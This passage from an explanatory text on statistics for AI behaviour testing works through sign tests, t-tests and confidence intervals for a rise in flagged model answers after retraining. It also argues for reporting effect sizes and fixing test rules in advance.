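The totals are the same as in the earlier example, where *z* was 8.1. But the whole rise comes from three prompts, and the other seven didn't change.

The sign test applies the logic of McNemar's test to whole prompts. It ignores the seven that didn't change and treats the other three as coin tosses. The p-value is the probability that all three land the same way:

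p = 2 × (1/2)³ = 0.25

With three changed prompts, the smallest p-value the test can give is 0.25. At least six prompts would have to change, all in the same direction, for the result to be significant (p = 0.03).

Unlike the sign test, a t-test on the changes in rate for the 10 prompts takes the size of each change into account. The mean change is 25 points with a standard error of 12.7, so the p-value is about 0.08 and the 95% interval is −4 to +54 points. The t-test is only approximate with 10 values this uneven, but it also gives much weaker evidence than the *z* of 8.1.

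Despite the p-value of 0.25, the retraining certainly changed the model's behaviour on three of the 10 prompts. On each of them, the rise from 5 of 30 to 30 of 30 is more than six standard errors. It is less clear how many other prompts would change. If the 10 are a random sample, the Wilson interval for the share of similar prompts that would change is 11% to 60%, and some of those might change in the other direction.

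The tester should look for what the three prompts have in common, such as a topic or phrase, and write new prompts with and without it rather than sample the same 10 again.

### Why report an interval anyway

Even when chance can't plausibly explain a change, its size is still uncertain. With 15 and 90 flags from independent prompts, Newcombe's interval for the difference is 19 to 31 percentage points, and the behaviour may have become anywhere from 3.6 to 10 times as common. A developer might respond differently to the two ends of that range.

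*The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of Fisherian “Tests” in Biology, and Especially in Medicine* criticises researchers for the "sizeless stare" of statistical significance, asking whether an effect exists without asking how much it matters. The article rejects the idea that a finding with p < 0.05 is automatically better than one with p < 0.11. The article is right that a p-value doesn't measure importance, though a p-value does give some information about whether chance could explain the result. Researchers may find the sizeless stare especially tempting when an effect is obvious, because the p-value looks impressive.

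Testers also need the interval for later comparisons. Suppose the developer retrains the model again and the count falls from 90 to 72. The drop from 30% to 24% has a p-value of 0.10, so it is only weak evidence of progress. If the report had only called the first rise "obvious", the next tester would have nothing to compare the new count with.

Combining studies also requires a measure of precision. Suppose a second laboratory runs 100 judgments per arm on other prompts and finds a rise from 6 to 24 flags, or 18 points. The usual method weights each estimate by one over its squared standard error. The standard errors are 2.9 points for the first study and 4.9 for the second, so the combined estimate is 23.1 points with an interval of 18 to 28. This method assumes that both laboratories measured the same true change, but the change could differ between prompts or judges.

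### Why run the test anyway

One reason to test even an obvious effect is that testers judge it obvious only after seeing the data. A rise from 30 to 45 flags, a 50% increase, looks large on a bar chart but just misses significance. A tester who expects retraining to cause harm might call it obvious, while one who wants to release the model might call it noise. If testers can skip the test whenever a result looks clear, which results get tested will depend on their expectations.

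In *Why Psychologists Must Change the Way They Analyze Their Data*, Wagenmakers, Wetzels and colleagues (2011) describe a related problem in nine studies by D. J. Bem, who claimed that future events influenced the responses of more than 1,000 participants. They found that the analysis was partly exploratory, so the data had helped to shape the tests, and that one-sided p-values may have overstated the evidence. Their own Bayesian analysis found weak or no evidence for Bem's claim. They argue that a controversial claim needs strictly confirmatory studies to convince sceptics. Bem's results were less clear than an 85-point gap, but testers don't know in advance which of their own results will be that clear.

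A rule fixed before the probe removes this discretion. It takes one line of code and one line in the report, such as "15 of 300 before, 90 of 300 after, a rise of 25 points (95% interval 19 to 31), p < 0.001". Printing the exact p-value would add nothing. The time saved by not debating which test to use is better spent rereading the flagged answers and checking how many prompts they came from.
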